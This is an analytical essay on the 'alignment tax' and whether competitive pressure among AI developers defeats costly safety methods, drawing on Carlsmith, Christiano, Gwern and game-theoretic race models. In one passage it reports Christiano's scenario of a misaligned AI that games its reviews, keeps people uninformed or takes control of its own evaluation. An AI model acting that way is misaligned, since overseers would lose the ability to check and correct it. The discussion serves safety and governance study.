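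According to *AI control on cheap*, an aligned system that is only 10 percent as efficient as its unaligned counterpart could oversee the training of an efficient aligned system. The inefficient system would then be needed only during training. This might make an otherwise hopeless method practical, but the developer would need enough time for the training, and a race makes time scarce.

Suppose the same method is used in a world with only one developer. Nobody can overtake this developer, so the method is adequately competitive despite the tenfold slowdown. It also solves the problem in Carlsmith's sense, provided that such slow systems can still deliver the main benefits. It is no closer to full competitiveness, because that standard depends on how the method would fare against extremely incautious rivals, whether or not they exist. The tax is also no closer to shrinking.

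A method with zero alignment tax might still go unused, perhaps because developers haven't heard of it or don't believe in the danger. If the method works at every scale, it meets both of the strictest standards for alignment tax, but without adoption it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition. Either nobody builds superintelligent agents, which counts as avoiding the problem, or somebody builds them without the method, and nobody can safely use their abilities.

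| | 10% slower | Ten times slower, with rivals | Ten times slower, no rivals | Free but unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carlsmith's definition | yes | only if the developer gets there in time | probably | no |
| Adequately competitive | very likely | probably not | yes | not if someone loses control |
| Fully competitive | doubtful | no | no | yes |
| Share falls to zero | no | no | no | yes |

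In the first three columns, the slowdown stays constant and the slower system is otherwise just as good. Carlsmith and Christiano did not go through these cases, so most of the entries are inferences from their definitions.

### One method, two verdicts

The method with the tenfold slowdown is adequately competitive only when there are no rivals, so adequacy depends on the circumstances in which a method is used as well as on the method itself. Similarly, a vaccine that has to be stored at −70 °C can end an epidemic in a country with many laboratory freezers but be nearly useless in one without reliable electricity.

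Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates the two sides of this relation. A *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that people can't choose, such as how much capability an AI agent loses if its reasoning has to stay readable to humans. A civilisation's *competence profile* is the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid failure. Its overall chance of avoiding failure is

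$$P(\text{no failure}) = \sum_i P(i) \times P(\text{no failure} \mid i)$$

where *i* runs over the possible problem profiles. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the profiles differ only in the tax on the cheapest method that works:

| Tax on the cheapest working method | Probability of this profile | Racing civilisation avoids failure | Coordinated civilisation avoids failure |
|---|---|---|---|
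| 5% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| 900% | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| **Overall** | | **about 61%** | **85%** |

Both civilisations have the same alignment methods, and each method carries the same tax in both. The coordinated one does better because it can accept a higher tax, and nearly all of its advantage comes from the profiles where the tax is high.

Carlsmith thinks competence depends mainly on making safety progress, judging risks accurately, and holding back capabilities when necessary. Safety progress can make a given level of capability easier to reach safely, while holding back reduces the pressure from rivals, so a civilisation can make a method adequate by doing either. This also means that no company can establish that it has solved alignment in this sense just by testing its own AI, because part of the evidence is about other companies.

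### Is an unused solution still a solution?

This brings back the objection that the view confuses a technical problem with a political one. If a chemist discovers a cure and hospitals refuse to buy it, we blame the hospitals and still call it a cure. *Alignment is not all you need* uses "solution" in the same way when it warns that people may have a solution to the alignment problem and fail to implement it properly.

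A reader made a related objection in *I think your definition of solving alignment here might be too broad?*, a comment on Carlsmith's notes. The reader argued that if we have superintelligent AI that really tries to help its users, we have surely solved alignment, even if misuse or a catastrophic failure to coordinate makes us miss out on the benefits. Carlsmith replied that his definition requires only access to the benefits, so people who could use AI to end disease but choose not to would still have solved the problem.

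This reply deals with the Benefits condition but leaves the Safety condition open to the same objection. If coordination fails and a rival's unaligned AI takes over, Carlsmith's definition counts that as a failure on alignment, however good the careful developer's method was. In the same exchange, while answering a point about AI systems that behave well only because people keep them like prisoners, he wondered whether he should instead talk about solving the existential risk from power-seeking AI, since that is what he cares about. That name would fit here too, because people could solve alignment as a technical problem and still be killed by power-seeking AI.

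The better reply to the objection is that any slowdown or expense a method imposes is part of the method. If an engineer gives a town a bridge design that costs fifty times its annual budget, the engineer can't blame the town for not building it, because the town could never afford to. A developer whose only safe method makes its systems ten times slower is in a similar position, because using the method might mean losing the race and letting someone more reckless shape the future.

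This reply doesn't cover the method with no alignment tax that nobody adopts. That method has no fault that researchers could fix, so it seems right to say that they solved the problem and everyone else ignored them. The test is whether a better method would have changed the outcome. Cutting a tenfold slowdown to 10 percent might well have saved the developer with rivals, but no improvement of that kind is possible when the tax is already zero.

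A treaty among the rivals might also have saved that developer, so the question doesn't show that the method was solely to blame. It does show that reducing a safe method's alignment tax is part of alignment work, and that researchers who stop once a method works, regardless of its tax, may be stopping too early.

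## The argument from competitive pressure

If an alignment method works but costs a lot, the case for calling the problem unsolved depends on what competing developers would do with it. The argument has four premises:

1. The method makes an AI system more expensive or less capable than its rivals.
2. Developers in competition refuse to accept that cost, or accept it and lose ground to those who refuse.
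3. The systems that the refusing developers build are enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. The alignment problem is solved only if people avoid the catastrophe.

If all four are true, the method doesn't solve the alignment problem, even if it never fails for the developers who use it.

In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano describes how refusing to accept the alignment tax could lead to catastrophe. He imagines an algorithm whose outputs both make money and raise the chance of disaster, for reasons its owner doesn't understand. If the owner avoids the risk by not using the outputs, competitors can take the money instead. The people willing to take the risk will then run the better companies and end up "actually steering the course of humanity".

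Whether a method has an alignment tax has to be settled case by case, and the argument doesn't apply to a method without one. But a tax that is low now may not stay low. Christiano gives the example of an AI agent that learns from a numerical reward that only roughly matches what people want. This may work for a simple agent but fail once the agent is sophisticated enough to exploit the mismatch. Developers would then need new alignment research for each generation of systems, and that research would compete with work on capabilities.

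The last premise is a choice about what "solved" means. Someone who counts knowing how to align AI as a solution can accept the other three premises and reject the conclusion, but they would still need to worry about a catastrophe.

### Why Christiano asks for competitive methods

One of Christiano's two reasons for seeking methods that add almost no overhead is that a developer that adopts an uncompetitive method on its own will fall behind. He expects that, by default, the most efficient AI systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who want unaligned AI. Laws could change this, but he calls enforcing such rules within one country "a huge headache", and a less careful country could overtake one that held back its AI industry.

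His other reason is that researchers can usually tell in advance whether a method will be about as competitive as the alternatives, but if not, they can't tell how large its alignment tax will be. A method that forbids a certain technique, for example, will have a small tax if the technique turns out not to matter, and an enormous one if the whole field comes to depend on it, as it did on the large neural networks that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of sensitive places.

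Christiano thinks it's very easy to look at an uncertain future, decide that a moderate tax will probably be fine, and be too optimistic. A strict standard makes that mistake harder. This is a good reason to aim for a very low tax, but it doesn't show that a moderate tax would lead to catastrophe. Someone who believes developers would readily accept a 30 percent tax could still aim for zero, just as engineers make a lift cable much stronger than its normal load requires.

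### Evidence that developers refuse the cost

An old proposal for making AI safe is to let it give advice but not act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this "tool AI" and used Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then carry out the result itself.

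Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person's approval takes half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can at most double the program's speed, a limit that no trading firm competing on microseconds could accept.

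The tax from human approval grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to check the result. The check adds 11 percent to the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it needs 5.4 seconds, but the person still needs a minute, so the check now adds about 1,100 percent. The same rule that hardly anyone minded at first could eventually slow work too much for anyone to keep it.

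The person may also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. It can also do anything a tool can do, by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This is less persuasive as an argument about the alignment tax, because many of his examples are choices inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A developer could allow these while still requiring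 approval before the system spent money or sent an email.

The economic argument is much better, and the industry has since moved in the predicted direction. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

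His argument, however, is about a rule that slows AI systems a great deal, and some rules between pure advice and full autonomy slow them less. For example, high-frequency trading programs act without human approval, but firms tightly restrict which actions they can take, which loses far less speed than requiring approval would. So competition may eliminate one safety method and leave a similar but faster one in common use.

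Leike's example of DALL·E 2, which lost users to less restricted image generators, is closer to a real test of whether safety measures drive customers away. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, and users may have switched because they could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers, which they couldn't do with DALL·E 2. The restrictions also stopped people from making pictures they wanted, so at most the case shows that customers dislike being refused. It provides little evidence about whether they would leave a company that spent more on making sure its AI wasn't seeking power.

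In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because a company that is 10 percent more expensive could lose many customers in the long run. Switching to a rival is especially easy for customers who use a model through an API (a connection that lets their own software send it requests).

### Reasons a developer might pay anyway

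Many customers will pay extra for reliability. A bank that wants an AI agent to move money would pay more for one that never sends it to the wrong account, and a developer that skimped on this would lose the bank's business. Competition therefore pushes developers to do more of this kind of alignment work.

But customers can pay only for reliability they can observe. Christiano compares a misaligned AI to an employee who doesn't care about the company but wants good performance reviews. He can do excellent work for years. If he fakes numbers to look good this week, his manager can start judging him on the whole month, and he will stop doing things the manager would discover within a month. The manager can fix each new problem the same way, by lengthening the review period.

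None of these fixes changes what the employee wants. Christiano worries about the case where AI systems do most of the work, including the checking, and find a way to get good reviews permanently, either by keeping people uninformed or by taking control of the reviews. Until that happened, the products would look reliable and no customer would have seen such a failure. The market therefore gives developers a reason to pay for alignment that prevents everyday mistakes, but much less reason to pay for protection against a failure nobody has experienced.

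Carlsmith's point that developers should fear a catastrophe too gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but each company controls only part of the risk. Imagine five companies, each of which independently adds a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by skipping an expensive method. The total risk is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

If one company adopts the method, the risk falls to about 7.8 percent, so that company bears the whole tax and still faces most of the danger. If all five adopt it, the risk falls to zero.

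A cut of nearly two percentage points in the chance of dying is still large, and an owner who believed these numbers might well accept the alignment tax to get it. The argument from competition is stronger if developers don't believe them. People disagree widely about the danger, and the developers who think it is smallest will be the least willing to accept the tax. Christiano also expects companies to reason that if they hold back, "someone else will do it even worse than us". A company that believes this may conclude that staying in the race makes everyone safer, whether or not it does.

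These replies show that developers will accept some alignment tax. They will probably accept it for improvements that customers notice, and some will accept a moderate tax out of fear. A large tax with no visible benefit is much harder to defend to investors.

### Could careful developers contain the others?

Even if some developers refuse the method, their systems might not be enough to cause a catastrophe, for example if a single careful developer is far ahead. For this to help, its lead must be longer than the delay that alignment causes, and rivals must not steal its technology. Christiano told Filan that thieves of technology usually stay a fair distance behind, "but not always". The leader would also have to use its advantage before the others caught up, such as by sharing its method or helping governments find and stop dangerous projects.

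In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Christiano said that the first developers of very advanced AI will probably live in a world that already contains a lot of AI that is almost as good. He said they won't make an enormous profit from being first, have much breathing room, or be able to be picky about how they use their systems. If so, no leader is likely to have the time or power to contain everyone else. Otherwise, one company might have enough power to dominate the world, which would be dangerous in a different way.

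Aligned systems might also outnumber unaligned ones. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, compares a world with a single superintelligence to a world with many. If each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a single one gives people roughly a 10 percent chance of safety, while in a world with many, about a tenth would be on people's side. That might be enough to bargain with, since small countries often get some of what they want by joining coalitions. People could also survive if only a critical mass of systems were aligned.

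This would require several things:

- The aligned systems would need enough computers, money and weapons, since numbers alone don't win conflicts.
- The unaligned systems would have to be unable to join forces against people. Christiano's fear is that they would share an interest in corrupting the data that developers use to judge them.
- Defence couldn't be much harder than attack.

The last of these is the most doubtful. Christiano considers an idealised case in which people with aligned AI can copy any strategy available to an unaligned AI with similar resources. If people start with 99 percent of the resources, they should keep about 99 percent of their influence over the future. But an unaligned AI could start a pandemic or destroy the food supply, which would harm people far more than machines. People can't sensibly copy that strategy, and a very small share of the world's resources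 might be enough to carry it out.

A majority would also have to last. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said that if everyone's property were completely secure, cautious people could simply take things slowly. In reality, faster technological progress tends to give its owners a larger share of the world's resources. Suppose that careful developers begin with 90 percent of all AI capacity, that careless developers multiply their capacity by some factor every year, and that an alignment tax *t* makes the careful developers' factor smaller by that fraction. The careful developers lose their majority after

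$$n = \frac{\ln 9}{-\ln(1-t)}$$

years. With a 10 percent tax, this takes about 21 years. With a 50 percent tax, it takes a little over three. This is only a toy calculation, and some careful developers would probably drop the method long before they lost their majority. It does show that a tax can be low enough for the careful side to stay in front for a useful length of time without being zero.

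### Who has to use the method

How low the alignment tax must be therefore depends on how many developers have to use the method. For example, five equally large developers might accept taxes of up to 50, 40, 30, 10 and 0 percent, respectively.

| Who has to use the method to prevent a catastrophe | Highest tax at which they would |
|---|---|
| All five developers | 0% |
| Any three of the five | 30% |
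| One developer with a decisive lead | between 0% and 50%, depending on which one leads |

If a single unaligned system could cause the catastrophe, the alignment tax can be no higher than the least willing developer will accept. In that case even a 1 percent tax is too much, and persuading the other four developers doesn't help. If aligned systems can contain a minority of unaligned ones, the limit depends on developers near the middle, who may be fairly reasonable. If one developer has a decisive lead, the limit depends almost entirely on that developer's character.

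The number of developers matters for the same reason. When every developer has to use the method, the one least willing to accept an alignment tax sets the limit on how large the tax can be. Each new company at the frontier might be less willing than all the existing ones, which would lower that limit.

### Does the argument treat the race as fixed?

A critic could accept everything so far and still object to using competitiveness as a test for research. People created the race between developers and can slow or stop it. If researchers discard every method with a high alignment tax because nobody would use it today, they will have nothing to offer a government willing to require one. The test might also draw researchers to methods that have a low tax because they don't do much.

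The low-tax condition may also be impossible to meet, and nobody may be able to prove that it's impossible. Researchers could then spend years looking for a method with almost no tax while neglecting one with a higher tax that would have been good enough.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano named coordination among developers as an alternative to removing the alignment tax, so he doesn't treat competitive pressure as fixed. He expects society to be able and willing to accept some tax. But he argues that a larger tax makes coordination harder, so researchers should make it as small as they can.

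At a tax of 40 percent, two of the same five developers would use the method voluntarily, and an agreement would have to bring in the other three. At 10 percent, four would use it, and the agreement would have to bring in only one. The lower tax doesn't remove the need for an agreement, since the last developer still refuses, but negotiating with one company or country is a lot easier than negotiating with three.

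Methods with a low alignment tax would be useful even without competition. Leike notes that a company with no competitors still loses money if its model is less valuable to customers or comes out later. Christiano guesses that without competition, the problem might still be a third as large as it is now, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical.

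He has a fair answer to the worry about wasted research as well. If no method with a low tax is possible, governments need to know that early, and the best way to find out is to try to develop one. Even a failed attempt could show what the obstacle is and give people a stronger reason to coordinate. He also thinks that people's behaviour will affect the outcome more than advance research will, but that behaviour is much harder to change. Increasing the amount of technical research by 10 percent would be "incredibly cheap", while a similarly big change in behaviour would take an enormous effort.

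Christiano favours methods with a lower alignment tax partly because a small number of researchers can work on them, a reason that depends on how many people are already working on each approach. His standard also requires a method to be secure, meaning it holds up even in very unfavourable conditions, and scalable, meaning it keeps working as AI becomes more powerful. Since a method needs both properties to be worth using, his argument doesn't imply that researchers should choose a method with a lower tax over a safer one.

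Coordination can also give researchers more time to find an alignment method, which a low tax doesn't do by itself. In a December 2022 debate with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture gave three reasons for pessimism about alignment: a race to the bottom, the difficulty of the problem, and the shortage of time. If he is right about the difficulty and the shortage of time, slowing the race would help even before anyone had a method to adopt.

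### The premises that carry the argument

The argument depends mainly on the claims that developers will refuse the alignment tax and that their unaligned systems will be enough to cause a catastrophe. How many developers would have to refuse depends on how many unaligned systems a catastrophe would take. If one is enough, only one capable developer has to refuse, and it's easy to believe that somebody will. If aligned systems can contain a minority of unaligned ones, most of the industry would have to either refuse the tax or accept it and fall behind. That is plausible if alignment requires human approval of every action, but much less plausible if the tax is a few percent.

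## What models of a technology race say about the cost of safety

The argument from competition assumes that developers will refuse a large enough alignment tax, but it gives no way to work out how large that is. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races that provide a way, at least for imaginary competitors. In most of these models, each competitor trades safety against speed or capability, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own.

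These models are useful for checking whether a low tax would make a race safe if developers behaved as the argument assumes. Often it would, but in some models a lower tax can make the race more dangerous. The models can't predict how Google or DeepSeek will behave.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams never finish an AI, so only the winner can cause a disaster.

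A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

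- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI then succeeds with a probability of just under *s* − *D*, so this option is worth about *s* − *D*.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The follower undercuts when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader doesn't want to lose, so it chooses the highest safety level that the follower won't undercut:

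$$s = \frac{D}{e} \quad\text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75 percent of the time. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer that to letting the leader win, which would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 to the follower.

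If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster then drops from 75 to 50 percent, even though the teams' technology and the size of the lead have not changed.

### Changing the price of safety

In this model, going from no safety to full safety always costs one unit of capability. That unit is the alignment tax, and it is easy to let it vary, though Armstrong and colleagues don't do so. Suppose that full safety costs *k* units, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. To win, the follower now has to choose a safety level below *s* − *D*/*k*. The same comparison as before gives

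$$s = \frac{D}{ke} \quad\text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

so the leader can choose full safety only when

$$k \le \frac{D}{e}$$

For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Cost of full safety (*k*) | Leader's safety level at enmity 0.8 | Leader's safety level at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The tax can even be larger than the lead. In the right-hand column, a leader 0.2 units ahead can accept a tax of 0.5. The follower could then overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.6, but would have only a 60 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 to the follower, because the leader's AI is certain to work. The lead limits the tax to its own size only at maximum enmity.

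This threshold is a small-scale version of Carlsmith's adequately competitive safety, since it depends on the rivals as well as on the method. (How long real leads are is a separate matter.)

When the teams are tied (*D* = 0), any tax above zero drives safety to zero under the formula. The highest score always wins, however small the margin, so each team could win by being very slightly less careful than the other. A real company with a slightly worse product usually loses only some of its customers, so we shouldn't conclude that a 1 percent tax would be ruinous whenever two companies are level.

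### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random, with all values between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. A larger *μ* makes differences in capability matter more relative to precautions, so raising it has the same effect as lowering *k*. Unless the risk is already zero, it always falls as *μ* rises.

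The table applies their formulas to *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity. Full safety then costs half of the possible range of capabilities.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, this is because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink. The average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so going from two teams to five halves both the gap and the largest tax a typical leader can bear.

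However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formulas give a 3 percent risk with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about where they stand. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether it needs to cut corners, as a leader can when it sees a rival close behind. But this result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), models a race that the better performer sometimes loses. It finds that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless small leads are very likely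 to decide the race, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less.

The result about the number of competitors has held up better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. They also find that, above a certain market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

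### When safety gets harder as AI improves

In the models so far, the tax doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let it change. Each competitor buys computation and splits it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). Its performance *p* and its safety *s* are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{A X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

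Here *s* is the odds that the competitor avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly its returns grow as spending increases. *θ*, the important parameter, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues treat a high *θ* as a large safety tax.

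A competitor's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a small lead makes it only slightly more likely to win. In the main version of the model, the losers can also cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues wanted to know what happens to safety when computation gets cheaper. For identical competitors, they found that cheaper computation makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is below *α*/*β*, and more likely if *θ* is above it. We can see roughly why by supposing that a developer responds to lower prices by using *c* times as much computation for both purposes. Its odds of avoiding a disaster then change by a factor of

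$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer uses 16 times as much computation as before. If its odds of avoiding disaster were 9 to 1 and *θ* is 0.5, they double to 18 to 1, or a 95 percent chance. If *θ* is 1.5, they halve to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. The developer used 16 times as much computation on safety in both cases, but in the second case the danger from its AI grew more than the extra safety work could offset.

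The same threshold decides whether a method meets Christiano's criterion, under which the share of resources that goes to alignment has to shrink towards zero. (This connection is not in the paper.) To keep its odds constant, a developer has to increase safety computation in proportion to

$$X_p^{\,\theta\beta/\alpha}$$

which grows more slowly than *X*ₚ only if *θ* < *α*/*β*. Imagine a developer that spends 10 percent of its computation on safety and then multiplies its performance computation by 100. At *θ* = 0.5, it needs 10 times as much safety computation, and the safety share falls to about 1 percent. At *θ* = 1.5, it needs 1,000 times as much, and the share rises to 53 percent. Both developers began with the same tax, so a low tax today is reassuring only if safety doesn't get much harder as AI improves.

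There isn't much evidence about *θ*. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. But a superintelligent system that doesn't seize power is very different from a chatbot that gives fewer harmful answers, and its alignment tax could also grow very differently.

The results are also less certain than theorems. The equations were too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in every combination they tried.

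### When cheaper safety raises the risk

Lowering the alignment tax never makes a disaster more likely in the two-team race, but it can in the race that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) describe in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Their paper is a preliminary draft about two states competing for military advantage, for example through AI weapons, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the players being states.

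The mechanism is *risk compensation*. When a risky action becomes safer, people do it more. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. If the increase in risk-taking is large enough, people end up in more danger than before.

In the model, each state's knowledge of the technology starts at level 1 or 2 and can rise to level 3 by chance. In every period, a state can wait or try to use the technology. If it tries, it can use the most capable version its knowledge allows or a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1. Both states have a reason to be patient, because a disaster is worse than losing and a state that waits long enough can win safely.

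Stafford and colleagues work through an example in which one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Using a version one level below the state's limit carries a 5 percent risk of disaster per attempt. They vary the risk of using the most capable version and look at the safest equilibrium available:

| Risk per attempt with the most capable version | What the states do |
|---|---|
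| Below about 17% | Both use their most capable version immediately |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use their most capable version |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version |

If researchers cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent, both states stop waiting and use the most dangerous version they have. This raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster.

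This reduces the alignment tax, because a state now gives up less capability to reach a given level of safety. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how big the reduction has to be to help. Two developers each have a powerful system with a 20 percent risk of disaster and a weak one with a 2 percent risk. Each will deploy the powerful system if its risk falls below 15 percent.

| Risk of the powerful system | What both deploy | Total risk |
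|---|---|---|
| 20% | weak system | 4% |
| 14% | powerful system | 26% |
| 5% | powerful system | 10% |
| 1% | powerful system | 2% |

Cutting the powerful system's risk from 20 to 5 percent still leaves the world in more danger than if researchers had done nothing. The total risk falls below its starting level only when the powerful system becomes safer than the weak one.

Several conditions have to hold for safety research to backfire in this way:

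- **The competitors are holding something back.** If they already use the most capable version at every stage, making it safer can only help. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the claim in the same way, to cases where competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies.
- **The improvement is partial.** Past a certain point, the competitors have no caution left to lose, and every further improvement lowers the risk.
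- **The weaker version is a reasonable substitute.** It has to be fairly safe, and its chance of success has to be neither too high nor too low.

Low enmity also makes the problem worse, even though it makes the race safer in every other respect. Friendly competitors start out more cautious, so their caution can fall further. Very hostile competitors may already be using all their resources.

Stafford and colleagues prove the result for states that are level and rely on numerical calculations when one state is ahead. They also assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. This assumption is generous, but it means that the problem doesn't come from the states failing to coordinate.

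The result is compatible with the view that alignment needs a low tax. A method that made the most capable AI completely safe with no tax would end the danger in this model too. The problem is partial progress. For example, a low-tax method that makes powerful systems somewhat safer can persuade developers to release systems they would otherwise have kept back. A method that only seemed to work would be worse, because developers would relax while the real risk stayed the same.

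Risk compensation can't occur in the two-team race because neither team can wait. One of them always builds the AI, so a lower alignment tax only affects how carefully it is built. How seriously we should take risk compensation therefore depends on whether AI developers are holding back systems they consider too dangerous. If they release everything as soon as they can, a lower tax can do little to make them less cautious.

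### Making caution cheaper or recklessness safer

Some kinds of safety progress seem much less likely to backfire than others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

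If both firms advance at the same pace as safety research, they face no risk, but their profits grow more slowly. Let *m* be the rate at which profits grow when both race, and let *h* be the risk of disaster per year while they do, assuming that this risk is constant. Starting level with each other and with safety research, the firms are better off pacing themselves together than racing when

$$h > (1-g)\,m$$

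The right-hand side is the growth they give up by being careful, so it works like an alignment tax.

If *m* is 10 percent and *g* is 0.5, both invented values, the firms give up growth of 5 percent a year by pacing themselves. If racing carries a 6 percent annual risk, they do better by pacing themselves, and the actual risk is zero. If a new technique cuts the risk of racing to 4 percent, racing becomes more profitable, and the actual risk rises from zero to 4 percent a year, which is another example of risk compensation.

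Speeding up safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cost of pacing falls to 2 percent a year, and the firms are better off being careful even at the lower risk. In this model, it is therefore safer for researchers to work on reducing the cost of caution than on reducing the danger of recklessness.

But firms won't necessarily be careful just because they would lose little by it. In a middle range of risk, the firms might either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities can. The two firms together would then lose almost nothing by pacing themselves, but a firm that slows down alone falls behind without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead.

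This is a more direct challenge to the view that a low tax is enough. If both firms expect a race, they may need to reassure each other before they can take advantage of the low tax. Transparency would help, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until release, because a firm that breaks its word can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

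### Laggards who don't give up

In the two-team race, a larger lead always allows at least as much safety. The follower either undercuts the leader on safety or drops out, and a team that drops out is assumed to be harmless. Jensen's blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* identifies this last assumption as a likely reason later models behave differently. When losers can also cause a disaster, a follower that takes desperate risks endangers everyone even if it loses.

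In Stafford and colleagues' model, a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of success. The laggard then risks using a technology it barely understands because losing would be worse. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The laggard waits if its technology has little chance of success or enmity is only moderate, and the race is then safer while it stays behind.

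Jensen's summary of his paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes a similar pattern. Safety tends to be high when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when the developers are evenly matched. It can be especially low when one is slightly ahead, since the others may trade safety for performance to catch up. Giving a careful developer cheaper computation can therefore backfire.

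The threshold *k* ≤ *D*/*e* therefore applies only if the follower gives up once it can't gain by undercutting. If the follower keeps gambling, a leader with a perfectly safe AI can still be harmed by a disaster its rival causes. A leader that uses part of its lead for alignment might make the race safer, because a rival that feels it is catching up has less reason to take desperate risks.

### Newer models and one experiment

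Most work since 2025 is further modeling, which can test whether a result holds under different assumptions but not whether real developers behave as the models assume. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses numbers that are closer to realistic than most, though Gan presents them as an illustration and not an estimate. It models three companies as they progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field.

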